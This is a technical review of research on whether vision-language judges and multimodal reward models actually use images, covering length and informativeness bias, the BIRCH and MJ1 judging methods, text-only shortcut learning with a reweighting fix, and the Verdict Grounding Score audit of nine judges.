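More informative answers are usually longer, and judges are well known to prefer long answers. Zou and colleagues measured length bias in the same way, as accuracy when people preferred the longer answer minus accuracy when they preferred the shorter one. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, length bias was 32.9 points for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with informativeness biases of 59.0 and 40.6.

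To remove the difference in length, they then had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair by repeating or rewording its content, without adding information, and kept only pairs whose answers were within five words of each other in length.

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge: bias before | After | VL-RewardBench: bias before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
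| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 | 40.2 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 60.2 | 36.7 | 60.6 | 42.3 |

Padding removed between 17% and 39% of the bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge, so length explains some of the bias but not most of it. The remaining bias may be overstated, though, because padding makes an answer repetitive and the padded answer was usually the less informative one. A judge that penalizes repetition would be more likely to choose the other answer for that reason alone.

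The paper also describes informativeness as the root cause of length bias, but its experiment doesn't establish this because the team never compared equally informative answers of different lengths.

### What a small accuracy gap can hide

The low reliance scores alone can't support Zou and colleagues' conclusion that judges are nearly blind to images. If removing the images changes 200 of a judge's 1,000 verdicts, 105 from right to wrong and 95 from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point, even though the images affected a fifth of the verdicts.

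Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, prove the general relation. If the judge sees the same fixed picture, such as a blank one, in place of every image, then

|accuracy with the real images − accuracy with the fixed picture| ≤ share of verdicts that change

A large accuracy gap therefore guarantees that many verdicts changed, but a small gap doesn't guarantee that few did.

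Zou and colleagues' results show signs of such cancelling. Judges had a stronger informativeness bias without the image, by up to 18.6 points. Suppose GPT-4o's bias rose by 10 points, from 59 to 69, while its accuracy fell from 66.45% to 65.46%. By the same arithmetic as before, its accuracy without the image would be 87.5% on the informativeness-driven pairs and 18.5% on the misleading ones. The image would then raise accuracy by almost 8 points on the misleading pairs and lower it by 2 on the others, for an overall gain of only 1 point. The measured reliance scores follow this pattern, with higher values on the misleading pairs for every judge and both benchmarks. The image seems to weaken judges' preference for the more detailed answer, but not enough to overcome it.

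Khanbayov and Kurban counted changed verdicts directly, in a different task where the judge assesses a single written solution to a question about an image. Blanking the image changed 77% of verdicts for four commercial judges and 24% for four open ones. Showing an unrelated image instead changed 57% and 41%, respectively. The commercial judges changed more verdicts when the image was blank than when it was unrelated, which suggests that they were partly reacting to the absence of any picture. These rates don't carry over to pairwise comparisons, because a judge can reject a single answer that has no image to support it but must still pick a winner in a forced choice.

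A changed verdict doesn't prove that a judge used the image properly, either. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked 13 vision-language judges to choose one of four labels for how figuratively a phrase was meant in each of 200 sentences. For example, "kicked the bucket" is figurative if it means someone died and literal if someone kicked an actual bucket. The sentence alone determines the label, and the prompt included an instruction to ignore any image.

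Adding an image that matched the phrase's meaning in the sentence changed 20.5% of the judges' labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. These changes were not visible in overall accuracy, since agreement with human annotators was 54.4% with no image, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. When the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction the images showed. The images made the labels less stable without giving the judges useful information.

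Accuracy differences can understate how much an image influences a judge. Counting changed verdicts can make the judge seem better at using the image than it is. A stricter test is to edit the image so that the correct verdict changes, though such tests also have problems.

### Newer judges differ widely

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 judges, many of them newer than GPT-4o. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, first with the right image and question and then with one of them missing or wrong. If the original score is y and the new one is y′, the measure is the average of

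max(y − y′, 0) / (y − 1)

A fall from 9 to 3 gives 6/8, or 0.75. A judge that always drops to the lowest score gets 1, and one that never lowers its score gets 0. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
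| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.208 | 0.989 |

All five judges penalised an answer to the wrong question almost as much as the scale allows. When the picture was wrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 penalised the answer nearly as heavily, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B deducted less than a third of the available points on average. "Nearly blind" therefore fairly describes some judges, but not all, when they score single answers.

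Letting a model reason first didn't consistently help. It raised the black-image measure from 0.113 to 0.391 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.177, below the ordinary version's 0.336. A high value shows only that a judge detects a missing or unrelated image. The judge may still miss a wrong colour or an extra train carriage.

### Could the pairs be solvable from text?

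Judges may also rely little on the image because of how the benchmark is built. If the wording of the answers reveals which one people preferred, even a judge with perfect vision gains little from the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, the answers' level of detail alone predicts 68% of the preferences.

When questions do require the image, removing it has a much larger effect. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to roughly 1–9% when six open-weight models answered such questions without the image. These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, and the numbers aren't directly comparable because a judge guessing between two answers is right half the time. The result still shows that models of this kind depend on the image when the text contains no clues to the answer.

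Text clues explain why judges do well without the image, but not why the image adds so little. GPT-4o still got about a third of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs wrong with the image available, which left plenty of room for improvement. Some of the labels it missed may be mistakes or matters of taste that no judge could be expected to match. But GPT-4o gained more than 9 points on the same benchmark when Zou and colleagues changed only the judging procedure, so the image must have contained useful evidence that GPT-4o didn't use with the ordinary prompt.

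### BIRCH: correct the answers, then compare

In the first procedure, the judge answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference. This lowered GPT-4o's informativeness bias from 59.0 to 48.9 points, but also lowered its overall accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1%. The reference was often too short, and the judge rejected true details because the reference didn't mention them. In one case, it marked down an answer for giving the correct position of a street sign.

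BIRCH, the method the team settled on, builds a fuller reference out of the two candidate answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects errors and removes claims that the image doesn't support, with a note on what it removed. For example, it replaces "Boeing 747" with "a commercial airliner" and adds that the exact model can't be confirmed.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one, which the paper calls the *anchor*.
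3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one, with the image still available.

The first two steps take one call to the model and the third takes another, which roughly doubles the time per pair, from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B. None of the steps requires training.

The table shows results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, with the ordinary prompt first and BIRCH second.

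| Judge | Overall accuracy | Informativeness-driven pairs | Misleading pairs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 → 75.8 | 85.3 → 90.1 | 26.3 → 45.3 | 59.0 → 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 → 73.4 | 79.9 → 83.4 | 39.3 → 52.0 | 40.6 → 31.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 → 75.1 | 82.2 → 86.6 | 29.3 → 50.7 | 52.9 → 35.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4 → 71.2 | 80.4 → 82.9 | 33.3 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 36.7 |
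| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 → 63.1 | 68.6 → 71.9 | 39.1 → 44.4 | 29.5 → 27.5 |

Across eight judges and both benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The gains were smallest for the older LLaVA models, which are worse at finding the errors, and for Phi-4-multimodal, which had less bias to remove. On a balanced set, GPT-4o's accuracy would rise from about 56% to 68%.

Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right on fewer than half of the misleading pairs. In one failure, a chart showed 5,200 million likes and the more detailed answer gave 5.2 million. The judge copied the wrong number into the anchor and then picked the answer that matched it. In another, the anchor was correct but the judge still preferred the more informative answer. The prompt for the last step describes the anchor as reliable and accurate, which probably makes its errors harder to catch.

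BIRCH's gains probably come from closer attention to the image. Giving the judge a caption of the image instead of the anchor made almost no difference, so extra text about the picture isn't enough. But the paper reports no run of BIRCH without the image, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from rewriting and comparing the text a second time.

### MJ1: describe the image first

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, start from earlier findings that a model pays less attention to the image as it writes more text. An ordinary reasoning judge gives its verdict at the end, when that attention is weakest. Their judge, also called MJ1, has to look first and works in five stages:

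1. It describes what the images show.
2. It lists the claims in each answer.
3. It checks each claim against its description.
4. It compares the answers on criteria for the task, such as accuracy and completeness.
5. It gives each answer a different score from 1 to 10.

The team first tried these instructions on an untrained model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, with 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Accuracy was 66.2% on image editing, up from 62.4% with a prompt for free-form reasoning, and 55.1% on reasoning about images, up from 53.4%. The second gain is only eight or nine more correct verdicts, so it could easily be chance.

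With the same instructions, accuracy fell close to chance when the team replaced the images with a blank square or shuffled them between pairs. As a share of the judge's accuracy above chance, this loss is much larger than Zou and colleagues found for most of their judges. The test probably explains much of the difference, because in image editing the answers themselves are pictures, and their text gives little indication of which is better.

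Kumar and colleagues then trained the model, first on written examples of the five stages and then with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind LLaVA-Critic-R1. The reward gives up to 0.2 for format, 1 for picking the right answer and 1 for consistency. To test consistency, the software swaps the two answers, along with the notes about them, and has the model redo the last two stages. The model gets the point if it still prefers the same answer. Before the team added the consistency reward, the model picked the first answer about twice as often as the second, but afterwards it picked them almost equally often.

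Trained MJ1 averaged 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 58.5% for the untrained model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is a strong result for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, but the paper doesn't isolate how much of the gain comes from describing the image first. Training also used 70,000 examples from areas that match the benchmark, and a judge with free-form reasoning might have gained a lot from them too.

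The consistency reward also doesn't require the judge to look at the image. A judge that always prefers the more detailed answer will still prefer it after the swap, and so receive the full consistency reward. Only the reward for correct verdicts penalizes this preference, and only on pairs where the more detailed answer is wrong. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a coherent description unrelated to the image and still pass the swap test, and that their method needs training pairs that can't be judged from text alone. They tested the blank and shuffled images only on the untrained model, so they didn't measure how much the trained MJ1 relies on the image.

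## Why do reward models trained on images learn text-only shortcuts?

MJ1's training method needs pairs that a judge can't settle from the text alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Devil Is in the Details* that popular preference sets contain surprisingly few of them. They trained reward models with and without the images. On new pairs from the same data set, the models that had seen no images were almost as accurate. On pairs from other data sets, even the models trained with images did much worse. The team's explanation is that the wording of the answers predicts the label, in a different way in each data set, and that a network learns such patterns more easily than it learns to check an answer against a picture. The evidence that text is enough within a data set is very strong, but it is less certain how much of the poor transfer these patterns explain.

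### Three data sets and nine tests

Li and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by adding a reward head and training with the Bradley-Terry loss. They kept the vision encoder frozen. The three training sets differ in where the labels come from:

- VLFeedback has four answers to each of about 79,000 prompts, with ratings from GPT-4V.
- POVID has about 16,000 pairs. Its creators took a standard answer and inserted false details to produce the rejected one.
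- RLHF-V has about 5,000 pairs, in which a person corrected a model's answer and the corrected version is the chosen one.

The team held out 1,000 VLFeedback prompts and 400 from each of the other sets for testing, and made sure that no image appeared in both training and test data. The table shows each model's pairwise accuracy on each test.

| Trained on | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
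|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The models averaged 91.4% on their own data sets and 68.1% on the others. The POVID model got every POVID pair right but did no better than guessing on RLHF-V. The perfect score suggests that the model used a shortcut, since checking answers against pictures is rarely that easy.

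### The text-only control

To see how well the text alone predicts the preferred response, Li and colleagues trained a second group of models on the same pairs with the images removed. They tested the models both with and without images, using the same data set each model was trained on.

| Images in training | Images in test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
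| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 | – |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 | 1.2 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 | 1.4 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 | 2.8 |

A model trained and tested without images lost only 1.2 points on average, and its scores of 85.4% to 99.5% must come from the text. Removing images from both stages is a better control than removing them only at test time, when changed verdicts can cancel out.

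The control shows that text is enough to predict these labels, but not that a model trained with images relies on text, because two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Some text cues are also valid signs of quality. An answer that contradicts itself is bad whatever the picture shows, and the text-only training in *BaseReward* produced useful judges of answers about images. But general cues to answer quality should carry over to other data sets, and Li and colleagues' text-only models did poorly on those, so much of what they learned must have been specific to one data set.

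### What gives the answer away?

POVID is the easiest case to understand. Suppose the question is what colour a bus is. The standard answer is that it's red, and the altered answer adds a man with an umbrella who isn't in the photo. A reward model could check the photo for the man, or it could learn, without using the photo, that details nobody asked about mark the wrong answer. This shortcut would be roughly the opposite of the informativeness bias that Zou and colleagues found in prompted judges.

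Li and colleagues found this pattern in POVID and tried to break it by slightly rewording both answers in one pair. Both the text-only model and the one trained with images then failed to give the correct answer the higher score. This single constructed example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

Models can also use answer length as a shortcut, but whether the longer answer is usually the chosen one depends on the dataset. It is in 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. A model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would usually be wrong on RLHF-V. This may help explain the 47.8%, but the models can't all have judged mainly by length, because the one trained on RLHF-V still got 75% on POVID.

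The team checked this by dropping test pairs until the chosen answer was longer as often as it was shorter. The text-only models' accuracy on their own data sets fell slightly but stayed high, so they must have learned other patterns too. Correcting for length alone doesn't seem to fix the problem. *BaseReward* reports that dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length during training brought no improvement.

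### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To test whether the models trained with images also depend on these patterns, Li and colleagues use a text-only model to split another data set's test pairs into two groups. One group has the pairs that the text-only model gets right, and the other has the pairs it gets wrong. The text-only model starts from the same weights as the image-trained model and learns from the same pairs. *Shortcut-Failure Degradation*, or SFD, is the difference in the image-trained model's accuracy between the groups:

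SFD = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

Suppose the text-only model gets 240 of 400 pairs right. The image-trained model gets 216 of those 240 right, or 90%, but only 72 of the remaining 160, or 45%. Its SFD is the difference, 45 points, although its overall accuracy of 72% looks respectable. If its mistakes were unrelated to the text-only model's, it would be about equally accurate in both groups and its SFD would be close to 0.

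When the models were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations and averaged 39.5. The models trained with images did much worse on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong.

The metric probably overstates the reliance on text. Some pairs are hard for any judge, and some have wrong labels, so two models would share some mistakes even if one of them used the image properly. A second image-trained model could provide a baseline. If splitting the pairs by its mistakes gave a gap of 30 points, an SFD of 39.5 would be much weaker evidence of reliance on text. The paper doesn't report such a comparison.

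### Why is text easier to learn from?

Biased data makes a text-only shortcut available, but the model could still learn to use the image as well. The second cause Li and colleagues give is that text patterns are easier to learn. An image contains a lot of detail, most of it irrelevant to the question, while an answer is short and much closer to what a language model already handles well.

The Bradley-Terry loss then reinforces whatever the model learns first, because a pair's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. If the wording alone gives the chosen answer a lead of 5, the gradient is about 0.007, compared with 0.5 when the scores are equal. That pair then barely changes the weights, even if the model hasn't learned to check the picture.

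An older experiment with image classifiers shows that ease of learning matters. In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) coloured handwritten digits so that colour and digit matched in 99% of the training images. A network trained on these images to name the digit scored only 50.3% on images with colours and digits mixed evenly, against 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. A network trained on the biased images to name the colour scored almost 100%. Colour and digit predicted each other equally well, but colour was easier to learn, so only the digit task suffered.

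Li and colleagues tested this cause and found weaker support for it. They varied the maximum number of sub-images the software can cut each picture into, which controls how much fine detail the model receives. Accuracy on the model's own data set hardly changed. On other data sets, more detail generally helped the POVID and RLHF-V models, but going from 6 to 12 sub-images barely lowered their SFD. More visual detail therefore helps somewhat, but doesn't stop the model from learning the shortcut.

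### Giving more weight to pairs where text fails

The remedy uses the text-only model during training, to find pairs that the wording doesn't settle:

1. Start two reward models from the same weights. One receives the images and the other doesn't.
2. For each pair, compute both Bradley-Terry losses: L for the model with images and L_text for the one without.
3. Compute a weight, which the paper calls the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient: w = L_text / (L + L_text).
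4. Train the model with images on w × L, and the text-only model on its ordinary loss. Treat w as a fixed number when computing gradients, so that it only sets how much each pair counts.
5. Discard the text-only model after training.

Suppose the model with images gives the chosen answer a lead of 1 in two different pairs, so L is 0.31 for both. In the first pair, the text-only model gives the chosen answer a lead of 3, so L_text is 0.05 and the weight is 0.05 / 0.36, or about 0.13. In the second pair, the text-only model gives the wrong answer a lead of 1, so L_text is 1.31 and the weight is 1.31 / 1.63, or about 0.81. The second pair counts six times as much as the first, although the model with images has the same loss on both.

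The formula has the same form as the one Nam and colleagues used for classifiers. They biased their helper network by training it to favour easy examples, whereas Li and colleagues only have to remove the images.

Li and colleagues also link the weight to information theory. Some uncertainty remains after reading the text, and ρ is the share of it that the image removes. If each loss equalled the true uncertainty that remained, the weight would be 1 / (2 − ρ), rising from 0.5 when the image adds nothing to 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty. Real losses on single pairs don't meet this assumption, which is why the first pair above can have a weight of 0.13.

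For the 8B model, the method raised average accuracy on other data sets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on the models' own data sets from 91.4% to 90.2%, shrinking the gap from about 23 points to 12. SFD fell in all six combinations. With smaller InternVL2 models of 2 and 4 billion parameters, accuracy on other data sets rose by 6.4 and 6.8 points.

Wrong labels can distort the weights in this method. If GPT-4V picked the worse answer in a VLFeedback pair, the text-only model may well disagree with the label, and the pair then gets more weight than an easy pair with a correct label. Including the loss of the model with images limits this effect, because the weight is only 0.5 when both models disagree with the label equally strongly.

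It's also unclear whether the method works because of the text-only model. *DA-DPO* (2026) gives more weight to difficult pairs in general and reports better results than ordinary DPO on most benchmarks, with VLFeedback among the training sets. It also did better on most measures than discarding the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs. Li and colleagues don't compare their weights with a general difficulty weighting like this, so part of their 10-point gain could come from giving hard pairs more weight.

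### Picking the best of 64 answers

For a more practical test, InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question in three benchmarks. Each reward model chose one answer per question, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. MMHal-V is a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader also sees the image.

| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
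| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Reweighting improved all nine results, though some gains were small. It mattered a lot in two cases because the standard model made the answers worse. The standard POVID model lowered the LLaVA-in-the-Wild score by 3.7 points, and the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5.

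The choice of data mattered at least as much as the training method. The standard model trained on VLFeedback beat both reweighted models trained on the other datasets on MM-Vet and LLaVA-in-the-Wild. Developers who can get more varied preference data should probably do that before adding reweighting. GPT-4o's preference for informative answers may also affect these scores.

### Do newer studies find the same thing?

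No 2026 study appears to have repeated the nine tests with newer reward models. Several related experiments suggest the same conclusion, including one that predates Li and colleagues' work.

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) removed all images from 10,000 pairs in an early version of VLFeedback, then trained a small chatbot on the remaining text with DPO. On MMHal-Bench, it did as well as a chatbot trained with the images, or slightly better. Their remedy adds pairs that have the same answer on both sides, but the original image on one side and a cropped copy on the other. Because the wording is identical, it can't predict the label. The full method raised the chatbot's score from 2.28 to 2.96. The method also includes a term that keeps the chosen answers from becoming less likely, so the image pairs may not account for the whole gain.

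Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, measured how much more likely each answer became during DPO training on RLHF-V, both with the image and with the question alone. For the preferred answers, the increase was larger without the image, so the model was partly learning to produce those answers whatever the image showed. This fits with Li and colleagues' findings on RLHF-V, although Chen and Li used LLaVA-1.5, which is older than InternVL2.

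The closest parallel to the text-only control comes from video. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined EmoPrefer, a set of human choices between two descriptions of the emotions in a clip. A 7B judge trained on the video, sound and text scored 66.8 on a measure where guessing gives about 50, and one trained on the text alone scored 66.5. A simple statistical model given only each description's length and the system that wrote it scored 65.8.

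The shortcut is to recognize which system wrote a description and favor the system that usually wins. Every pair compares descriptions from two different systems, and the systems' win rates range from 32% to 79%. The trained judges aren't given the systems' names, but even a basic word-count classifier can identify the system from the text 99.5% of the time. When people preferred the description from the system that usually loses, the judges still chose the usual winner's description in 63 to 80% of cases.

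EmoPrefer also shows a limit of such remedies. Yang and colleagues trained a judge whose score could not track a description's length or the win rate of the system that wrote it, and the judge's accuracy fell to chance. They caution that this may also have removed real differences in quality, since better systems presumably write better descriptions. Li and colleagues' reweighting worked because their data contained something to learn besides the shortcut. Reweighting can do little if a data set has almost no such signal or the model can't learn it.

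Newer base models can also pick up clues to authorship. Li, Fan and colleagues trained one version of their Qwen3-VL reward model with people's captions as the chosen answers and a model's captions of the same images as the rejected ones. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, and when it chose among a chatbot's captions, it favoured those with more invented objects. In their standard training pairs, the two answers differ by one edited fact, so they share an author and style, and usually a length. The pipeline behind *DT2IT-MRM* takes both answers from one model for a similar reason.

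For text reward models, *DynaCF* (2026) also reweights training pairs to counter shortcuts, but its developers haven't tested it on models that read images.

### Other reasons for poor transfer

A reward model can fail on a new data set without relying on text. The labels in the three sets are based on different criteria. VLFeedback's labels also reflect helpfulness and ethics, while RLHF-V's come from fixing mistakes. Li and colleagues assume that one consistent standard fits all three sets. If it doesn't, even a reward model that interpreted every image correctly would lose accuracy when trained on one set and tested on another.

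The amount of data could also matter. The team cut VLFeedback to 3,000 prompts, fewer than either of the other sets has, and the resulting model still averaged 78.8% on the other two tests, compared with 79.3% for the full set. They conclude that size isn't decisive. But each VLFeedback prompt has four answers, which can form up to six pairs, so 3,000 prompts may still provide as many as 18,000 pairs, which would be more than POVID or RLHF-V has. The variety of models that wrote the answers may also help the reward model on unfamiliar data.

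Some data sets transfer badly. In *BaseReward*'s experiments, training on MMIF, a set of 22,000 image pairs, gave 43.2% on VL-RewardBench, and training on the text-only set SHP gave 35.9%. The paper suggests this is likely due to low quality or too little variety.

Even pairs that seem to require the image can train a reward model badly. Li, Fan and colleagues used captions of other images as the rejected answers, so the model should have had to look at the picture to choose the right caption. Their model reached 99% accuracy in training but scored below the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench. They blame a length and style shortcut. Their analysis also suggests a different problem, that such pairs mainly teach the model to judge whether a caption fits the picture's topic. A caption about horses by a fence fits a photo of horses by a fence, even if it gets the fence's colour wrong.

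## Does a low grounding score show that a judge ignores the image?

Khanbayov and Kurban edit the picture so that a different verdict becomes correct, which neither the image reliance score nor Shortcut-Failure Degradation involves. They argue that a judge whose verdict stays the same after the edit hasn't necessarily ignored the image, because it may have read the original correctly and missed the edit. They are right that a low score alone can't show which happened. Their evidence that a low score would often mislead people is weaker, because only two of the six false alarms they report are clear.

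### Making a false claim true

Suppose a bar in a chart stands for 40 units, and a written solution gives its value as 60. A judge that checks the chart should reject the solution. Khanbayov and Kurban then redraw the bar at 60 and leave the text unchanged. The solution is now correct, so the verdict should change, but a judge that uses only the text has no basis for changing it.

Some verdicts change even when nothing relevant has changed. To measure this, the team also saves the original image again in a slightly different encoding, with the same content. The *Verdict Grounding Score*, or VGS, is the difference between the two rates:

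VGS = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by re-encoding

For Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, the edit changed 61 of 100 verdicts on charts and re-encoding changed none, so its VGS was 0.61. A judge that ignores images scores 0, and one that is right about every original and edited image scores 1.

Re-encoding doesn't reproduce the marks that an editing tool leaves, so the team also used the same tool on an irrelevant part of the image as a control. Subtracting the response to that edit, instead of the response to re-encoding, changed the VGS of eight judges by only 0.025 on average, so the judges were mostly reacting to the content. The paper is inconsistent about whether Gemini 3.5 Flash also had this control.

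### Why a judge might miss the edit

A model can recognize a familiar object and still miss a change to it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked five models, all now old, to count things such as the stripes on a logo or the legs of an animal. The models were right every time on the original pictures. After the researchers made changes such as adding a fourth stripe or a fifth leg, average accuracy fell to 17%, and about three quarters of the answers matched the count expected for the unaltered object. A judge with this weakness would give the same verdict after many edits and get a low VGS.

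In other cases the model encodes the change, but its answer doesn't reflect it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian et al., 2026) tested ten models on images of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. A simple classifier could recover the colour from the models' early layers about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow".

Earlier text can also keep a model from using a new image. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about one picture, then swapped it for a similar one with a different answer and added a line such as "let me check the image again". The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model scored 34.1%, compared with 88.8% when it saw only the second picture. It scored 85.4% when the request to look again came in a new user message. So the model could read the new picture, but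 it had been continuing from its earlier reasoning.

Training on answers with false visual details may reduce both kinds of failure. When Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge-VL-7B this way, wrong verdicts from misreading the image fell by more than a quarter, and those where the model read the image correctly but didn't use that reading fell by almost half.

VGS doesn't distinguish either failure from that of a judge that never looks at the image. Khanbayov and Kurban avoid choosing between the explanations by defining a judge's reading as the value its verdict uses, so the verdict changes only if that value does. This makes "missed edit" broad enough to include edits that the judge detected but then disregarded. A developer would probably consider those grounding failures too.

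### Detecting an error in the original image

The team's second measure, the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR), is the share of cases in which the judge scores a true solution above one with a false visual detail. Both solutions answer the same question, and no edited image is needed.

Let π₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and π₂ the same share for edited images. Under the team's assumptions, the judge scores the true solution higher exactly when it reads the original detail correctly, so GEDR equals π₁. After the edit, its verdict on the false solution changes exactly when it reads the new detail correctly, so the share of changed verdicts equals π₂. Therefore

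missed edits = π₁ − π₂ = (GEDR − VGS) − share changed by re-encoding

VGS already subtracts the changes from re-encoding, so that term cancels. What remains is GEDR minus the share of verdicts that the edit changed.

Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged a GEDR of 0.87 and a VGS of 0.70 across four data sets. Re-encoding changed about 0.03 of its verdicts, which leaves 0.14 of the 0.17 difference for missed edits. VisualPRM-8B, an open reward model trained to score the steps of a solution, averaged a GEDR of 0.85 and a VGS of 0.57. Subtracting 0.03 for re-encoding from the 0.28 difference leaves 0.25.

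The formula gives the net drop in correct readings, so any new correct readings offset some of the lost ones. Suppose a judge reads the detail correctly in 80 of 100 original images and 60 of the edited ones. The formula gives 0.20. But if the judge had misread 5 of those 60 before the edit, it now misreads 25 of the 80 it had read correctly.

### The audit of nine judges

Khanbayov and Kurban tested five open-weight and four commercial judges on 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 images from HallusionBench, 16 bar charts with yes-or-no questions from MathVista, and 22 maps from ScienceQA. People checked 50 edits from each of ChartQA and HallusionBench and found them all valid. The team dropped a fifth data set, GQA, because only 70% of its edits passed this check after seven rounds of fixes.

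The first three score columns are averages over the four data sets. The last column applies the formula to ChartQA alone.

| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Missed edits | Missed edits, ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
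| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

If edited images are no easier to read than the originals, VGS shouldn't exceed GEDR. VGS was lower than GEDR in 32 of the 36 combinations of judge and data set, and equal to it in three. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, where VGS was 0.44 and GEDR 0.38, a difference of one item out of 16. The difference between the two scores was statistically significant in 25 of the 36 combinations.

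The pattern is a weaker test of the theory than it appears from the count, because the team had seen the pattern before working out the explanation. They then wrote down the same prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before running it, and the prediction held on all four data sets. This is better evidence, but it comes from only one judge.

Weighting the data sets equally also gives the small ones a lot of influence. Most of the difference in missed edits between VisualPRM and Gemini 3.5 Flash comes from the 38 items in MathVista and ScienceQA. On ChartQA the two differ by only 0.04, which is too little to rank them with 100 charts.

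### What a GEDR near 0.5 means

A judge without the image can only compare the solutions' text. If the solutions are equally plausible, it should score the true one higher at most half the time, and less often if it gives some pairs equal scores, because a tie counts as a miss. A GEDR clearly above 0.5 is therefore evidence that the judge uses the image. A GEDR near or below 0.5 provides no such evidence, but it doesn't prove that the judge ignores the image.

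Two judges have averages in that range, 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.48 for Llama-3.2-Vision, but their results vary widely by data set. Claude reached 0.95 on ScienceQA and 0.71 on HallusionBench, but only 0.21 on ChartQA. Llama reached 1.00 on ScienceQA and 0.00 on MathVista, where it gave every input the same score. Some of these individual results are evidence that the judges use the image, but the averages aren't.

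### Two clear false alarms out of six

A developer might reject any judge with a VGS below 0.20 for not using the image. Khanbayov and Kurban count six combinations of judge and data set in which this would be a mistake, because GEDR is above 0.5. In four of them, though, it is only 0.51 to 0.58. Llama's 0.51 on ChartQA, for example, comes from 100 charts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so Llama could easily be guessing.

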